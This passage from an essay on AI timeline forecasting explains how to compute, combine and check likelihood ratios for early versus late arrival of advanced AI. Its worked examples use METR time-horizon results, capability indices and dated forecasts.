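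METR's Thomas Kwa suspected that time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate this parameter, and left it out of his own model, which has 8 parameters instead of 33. In his model, the automated share of research approaches 100% but never reaches it, whereas in the AI Futures Model, AI eventually does all the coding. A hypothesis such as "AI automates all coding before 2030" is therefore false in every run of Kwa's model. To compare ratios from the two models, a forecaster needs a milestone that both can reach, such as 99% automation.

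### Combining models

A forecaster who can't choose between models can use several, but shouldn't average their likelihood ratios. The calculation averages the probabilities first and divides afterwards:

P(observation | early) = sum over models of P(model | early) × P(observation | early, model)

The same formula with "late" in place of "early" gives the denominator. Suppose model A gives the observation a probability of 30% under early arrival and 10% under late, for a ratio of 3. Model B gives 5% under both, for a ratio of 1. With equal weights on the models, the average probabilities are 17.5% and 7.5%, and the combined ratio is 2.3. The average of the two ratios, 2, is too low because it counts both ratios equally even though model B gave the observation a lower probability.

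The weights are the probabilities of each model given early arrival and given late arrival, and these usually differ. If both models are equally credible beforehand but A makes early arrival much more likely than B does, then supposing early arrival makes A more credible:

| Chance of early arrival in A | In B | Observation given early | Observation given late | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
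| 50% | 50% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 20% | 25% | 6% | 4.2 |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1.1 |

In the second row, the combined ratio is higher than the ratio from either model alone. The observation favours A over B, and A gives early arrival a higher probability than B does, so part of the evidence for early arrival comes from the shift in weight towards A.

In the Mythos Preview example, combining model settings can raise or lower the ratio. Equal weights on median doubling times of 5 and 7 months give 20.4% in early runs and 8.2% in late ones, a ratio of 2.5, although each setting alone gives 2.2. Equal weights on the three growth curves give 22.5% and 10.7%, a ratio of 2.1, which is lower than for any of the curves alone. The curves imply different arrival dates for AI, but the observation doesn't help distinguish between the curves, so the differences in dates only add noise.

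In practice, a forecaster can avoid working out the weights by running each model in proportion to its credibility, pooling the runs, and counting as before. Lifland and colleagues already combine their time-horizon, uplift and revenue anchors as a weighted mixture, so a forecaster could draw an anchor for each run along with the other parameters. After the observation, each anchor's weight should change in proportion to the probability of the result under that anchor.

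This average can't include methods that don't produce a likelihood. The November update compared its filtered model with several simple extrapolations, whose dates for a superhuman AI researcher ran from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these extrapolations start from recent progress and carry it forward, so they give an arrival date but no probability that the recent progress would happen.

It also makes sense to leave some probability for the possibility that every listed model is wrong. The most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report implied. If a forecaster had put 90% on that model and 10% on "something else", and such a speed-up had a 20% chance under "something else", the observation would raise "something else" to 36%. The 20% is a guess, but leaving out "something else" would mean treating the model as certainly right.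 Lifland and colleagues considered both parameter and structural changes to explain their miss, and could not reach a strong conclusion.

### Does "accelerating" mean anything?

A more basic objection is that no scale of AI capability has a natural unit, so nobody can say whether progress is steady or accelerating. The best ECI scores have risen roughly along straight lines, while time horizons have grown exponentially. Yet the two largely track each other, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about 5 ECI points, and there is no obvious reason to treat either scale as the true one.

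Measuring progress by time horizon in hours gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was a little under five hours, and Opus 4.6's was about seven hours longer, so by this measure one upgrade added more than all previous AI progress. Taking the logarithm avoids this, but using the logarithm is also a choice. The ECI's equal steps likewise depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve of the same basic form.

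For a fixed model, the choice of scale does not affect the likelihood ratio. "At least 16 hours" is the same event as "at least 4 on a base-2 logarithmic scale", so it has the same probability in every run. For an exact reading, changing the scale multiplies the probability densities under early and late arrival by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. This holds only if the forecaster converts the predictions and the measurement error along with the reading.

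The scale matters when somebody picks a curve because it looks simple. Mythos Preview came 4.4 months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was 11 hours longer. On a scale of hours, a straight line through those two points would take 85 years to reach the 2,560 hours that stand for advanced AI in the example, but on a logarithmic scale it would take two years. A longer record rules out the straight line in hours, but as titotal's two curves show, it can still leave a choice between curves with enormously different forecasts for 2030.

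Plotting progress against effective compute instead of the calendar doesn't solve the problem. Lifland and colleagues point out that defining effective compute requires a measure of capability, because software efficiency is the compute saved at equal capability. They model the ECI as linear in the logarithm of effective compute, and AI Futures Project expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially on the same axis. If both are right, the rule of 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon must eventually fail, with each further doubling taking fewer points.

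Agreement between scales can also come from a shared error. The ECI and METR's time horizons both sped up in 2024. One critic of both scales found that benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards separate strong systems from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do. METR's suite changes in a similar way where very short tasks give way to longer ones, and the leading systems reached that point at around the same time. Sharper tests can make steady progress look faster on both scales. The acceleration may still be real, but a forecaster should give the two measures a shared error instead of counting them as independent confirmation.

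## Checking a ratio before relying on it

Someone who gets a likelihood ratio from another forecaster usually sees one number and a description of the result behind it. The first check is to ask what the ratio would have been if the result had gone the other way, which doesn't require access to the simulation.

### The ratio for the other outcome

Every possible outcome has a ratio, and the ratios can't all favour the same hypothesis. In the Mythos Preview example, the ratio for early arrival is 2.2 if the measured horizon is at least 16 hours and about 0.86 if it is below 16 hours. The table starts from even odds.

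| Outcome | Chance of this outcome | Probability of early arrival afterwards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 16 hours | 16.8% | 69.0% | 11.6% |
| Below 16 hours | 83.2% | 46.2% | 38.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 50% |

A small chance of a large rise in the probability of early arrival balances a large chance of a small fall, so the expected update is zero. This is true of any model. Multiplying the probability of each outcome by the probability of early arrival given that outcome gives the probability that both occur, and adding these products over all outcomes gives the forecaster's original probability of early arrival. A forecaster who expects next month's results to raise that probability should therefore raise it now.

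The two ratios also reveal the probabilities behind them:

P(observation | late) = (1 − ratio if it fails to occur) / (ratio if it occurs − ratio if it fails to occur)

Here the formula gives 0.14/1.34, or 10.4%, for late arrival, and multiplying by 2.2 gives 23% for early arrival. Suppose a forecaster claims a ratio of 2.2 for success but says that failure would not have been evidence either way, a ratio of 1. The formula then gives a probability of zero, which would mean success was impossible under both hypotheses. If the forecaster instead gives a ratio of 0.3 for failure, the formula gives 37% under late arrival and 81% under early arrival, and one can then check whether they really thought success was that likely.

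### Evidence counted twice

A ratio misleads if the forecaster has already used the observation to set the model's parameters, and the number may still look normal. Suppose someone weights the runs in the Mythos Preview example by METR's result, then uses the weighted runs to calculate a ratio for the same result. They get 2.3, almost the same as the correct 2.2. But the weighted runs already give early arrival a 69% chance, and applying the ratio to that counts METR's result a second time, raising the chance to 84%.

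Dates are the best way to catch double-counted evidence. METR's January 2026 table of doubling times ends with Claude Opus 4.5, so a model fitted to that table does not include data on Mythos Preview. The AI Futures Project added newly evaluated systems to its data for the April update, so a ratio for those systems' horizons, calculated with the April parameters, would count them twice. The probability of the observation can be another clue, as in the weighted runs, where it is 27%, up from 17%.

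To correct the error, the forecaster can calculate the ratio with the last parameters that predate the observation. They can also skip the ratio and read the chance of early arrival directly from the fitted model, which already includes the update.

Applying a correctly calculated ratio can still count evidence twice if the reader's odds already reflect that evidence, even indirectly through a related result. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a horizon of 16 hours from the system's general capability score, a month before METR published its estimate. The prediction used a line fitted to 14 reasoning models with an R² of 0.977, though that measures only how well the line fits the data used to draw it. A reader who had updated on the capability score in April learned less from the horizon in May. That reader needs the probability of the horizon given the score,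 under early and under late arrival, and the ratio of those two probabilities is probably closer to 1 than a ratio that ignores the score.

### Results picked for being striking

People tend to calculate ratios for results that surprised them. A warning sign of this is that nobody named the measure and threshold in advance, or that the forecaster follows many measures but reports on only one.

Suppose a forecaster follows ten measures, each with a 23.2% chance of an impressive result under early arrival and 10.4% under late, as in the Mythos Preview example. Suppose also that the measures are independent within each hypothesis. At least one of the ten impresses in 93% of early cases and 67% of late ones. So if all we know is that the forecaster found something impressive, the ratio is 1.4. If we learn that exactly one of the ten impressed, the other nine count as well:

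2.2 × 0.86⁹ ≈ 0.56

The full record is then evidence for late arrival, although the headline result alone had a ratio of 2.2. Real measures overlap, so nine disappointing results would count for less than they do here. The correction is still to use every measure the forecaster was following, including the dull ones.

Testers also choose which systems to evaluate. METR warns readers not to treat its published horizons as a complete record of the most capable systems, because it has limited capacity and gives priority to evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI. Its results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent systems without a horizon. If METR skips a record-setting system, growth looks slower than it is. A simulation can account for this by giving each new system a probability below 1 of getting a published score.

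### Saturated and changed tests

The usual sign of a saturated test is an interval that extends much further above the estimate than below it. On METR's original suite, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. Adding long tasks reduced this to 2.3 times.

METR's June 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 set no upper limit on the system's abilities. If such a test would give the same result for a time horizon of 30 hours and one of 300, the result can't help distinguish between them. The forecaster should record it as a lower bound and look for other evidence about the upper end. For example, METR saw the system sometimes misread nuanced instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task, and judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

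Changes to the tasks are harder to spot because the name of the measure stays the same. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 for its January revision. The table shows how these changes affect the measured growth between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which were released about 3.6 months apart. The last column compares a doubling time of 4 months with one of 6, using an error of 0.7 doublings.

| Scores used | Growth in doublings | Implied doubling time | Ratio for 4 months against 6 |
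|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the original suite | 1.07 | 3.4 months | 1.2 |
| Both from the revised suite | 0.58 | 6.2 months | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 original, Opus 4.5 revised | 1.21 | 3.0 months | 1.3 |

None of these ratios is strong, but the revision reverses the direction of the evidence. The fastest growth figure is an error that comes from mixing the two suites.

METR changed its suite again in November, so anyone who measures growth from Mythos Preview's 16 hours to November's work week is comparing results from two different tests. It is better to compare systems scored on the same version. If that isn't possible, the forecaster can add an error for the switch. METR's January table has both old and new scores for seven systems, and the changes have a standard deviation of about 0.65 doublings, nearly as large as the measurement error in the Mythos Preview example. If the two horizons in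 that example had come from different suites, the extra error would have lowered the ratio from 2.2 to 1.7.

The analysis behind a horizon can also change. METR (2026) made a statistical correction on 3 March that lowered recent horizons by up to a third of a doubling, so before comparing a horizon published in February with one published in May, a forecaster should check that METR has recalculated the February figure.

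ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time itself even when the suite and the analysis are fixed. Outsiders can't check this without data from METR, which he has requested.

### Too few runs

A ratio of two simulated frequencies has a sampling error, which is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the observation occurs in k₁ of n₁ early runs and k₂ of n₂ late runs. Then:

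standard error of ln(ratio) = √(1/k₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/k₂ − 1/n₂)

The standard error of the ratio is approximately the ratio times the standard error of ln(ratio). A 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96 × standard error of ln(ratio)) to the ratio multiplied by the same factor. The table applies this to the Mythos Preview example, with half the runs early and half late, counting hits in whole runs.

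| Total runs | Early hits | Late hits | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.9 to 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 116 | 52 | 2.2 | 1.6 to 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 1,160 | 520 | 2.2 | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| 10,000, with no measurement error | 320 | 5 | 64 | 26 to 155 |

The last row has as many runs as the one above it and a far wider interval, because the smaller count of hits matters most. With 5 hits the relative error is about 1/√5, or 45%, and with 100 it is about 10%. So a reader should ask for the number of hits in each group, and the total number of runs is a poor substitute. (For weighted runs, the effective sample size within each group gives a rough idea of the precision.)

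Sometimes no late run produces the observation, and the estimated ratio is infinite. If none of n runs match, the true frequency could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For example, if 400 of 5,000 early runs match and none of 5,000 late runs do, the late frequency could be as high as 0.06%, so one can say only that the ratio is probably above about 130. More runs will reduce this uncertainty but can't fix any of the other errors, so a very precise ratio may reflect only a large number of runs.

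### Testing on held-out dates

The checks so far can catch a badly calculated ratio, but the model may also predict badly. An analyst can test this by freezing the model at an earlier date, predicting the scores published afterwards, and counting how many fall inside the stated ranges. About eight in ten should fall inside an 80% range.

METR's original suite can be used for a small test of this kind. In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of 56 minutes. The table extends that trend and allows an error of 0.7 doublings.

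| System | Release | Forecast (minutes) | 80% range | METR's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 66 | 35 to 123 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 95 | 51 to 178 | 138 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 134 | 72 to 249 | 173 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 136 | 73 to 253 | 289 |

Three of the four scores fall inside the forecast range, which seems about right, but all four are above the central forecast, which suggests that growth was faster than the frozen trend. This is weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because every forecast starts from the same score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An underestimate of that score would produce the same pattern.

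Four scores are also too few to test the width of the ranges. If the ranges were right and the scores independent, three or fewer would fall inside 59% of the time. With ten scores, five or fewer would fall inside only 3% of the time, so that result would be a reason to suspect the ranges are too narrow.

Freezing a model properly is difficult because the forecaster has to use the scores, equations and error term as they stood on the earlier date. The table does not use the earlier error term, because the 0.7 comes from an interval that METR published in 2026.

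Published tests of time-horizon methods mostly check predictions of held-out task results. METR removed one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted each system's curve, and predicted its results on the missing family. Nguyen and Fithian used five-fold cross-validation, predicting each fifth of the data with models fitted to the other four-fifths. These tests show which curve best describes how a system's success depends on task length, but they can't show whether horizons will keep doubling. Nguyen and Fithian's models don't use release dates.

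### Forecasts recorded in advance

A forecast written down at the time doesn't need to be frozen, but it does need to include near-term predictions, because a date for advanced AI can't be confirmed until that date comes. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting anything, but says it would have been better if the company had been more precise and had added predictions for the years in between.

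In late 2025, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max held the record at 2 hours 42 minutes, METR staff answered a poll about the longest 50% horizon by the end of 2026. On average, 12 people gave a 68% chance of more than 16 hours, and 10 gave a 29% chance of more than 32 hours. Fitting a bell curve to these averages on a logarithmic scale gives a median of about 22 hours. METR's November estimate of roughly a work week is above both thresholds, including the 32 hours that the staff gave less than even odds of exceeding.

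When run to the same date, the model from the Mythos Preview example gives 83% and 51%. These figures look better than the staff's, but they don't test the model, because its parameters were set after the November result, while the poll was taken before it.

The poll's answers were also conditional on METR still reporting something like its existing metric. The staff put the chance of a clear resolution at around 60%, because the suite had so few tasks above eight hours. The lack of a usable figure was therefore a possible outcome with its own likelihood ratio. This outcome is more likely under early arrival, since fast progress makes tests too easy sooner. If its probability were 50% under early arrival and 30% under late arrival (assumed figures that average to 40%), the ratio would be about 1.7 in favor of early arrival. A forecaster who updates only on a reported number would miss that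 evidence.

Cotra recorded her median of 24 hours on 14 January 2026. On 5 March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. The November estimate is closer to the January forecast than to the March one. The year isn't over and the suite has changed, but because both forecasts are dated, readers can ask whether she overreacted to one noisy result.

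Her other forecasts show why it matters whether a forecast includes a range. She gave a median of 169 for the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. She gave no range, so we can't say how surprised she should be that the result beat her median. For the combined annualised December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, she gave a median of $110 billion, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion, so we can score that forecast properly in January.

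She also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20%. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about five of the ten by then. By her count on 13 August, AI had clearly managed two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. One more was probable, two were unclear and five had not been done.

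One unclear case was whether AI could produce a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. AI had proved new theorems by then, but several people told her that it couldn't write them up well enough, and her wording hadn't distinguished proving a theorem from writing the paper. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She didn't think this should automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, partly because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

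### What a reported ratio should state

- The level of AI and the cut-off date that separate early arrival from late.
- The exact observation, including the version of the test, and whether anyone named it before the result came in.
- The probability of the observation under each hypothesis, and the ratio for every other outcome, including no result.
- The version of the model and the date of the newest data behind its parameters.
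- The size of the measurement error and where it comes from.
- The number of matching runs in each group, with an interval for the ratio.
- The ratio under at least one other plausible set of equations.
- How often later scores have fallen inside the model's stated ranges.
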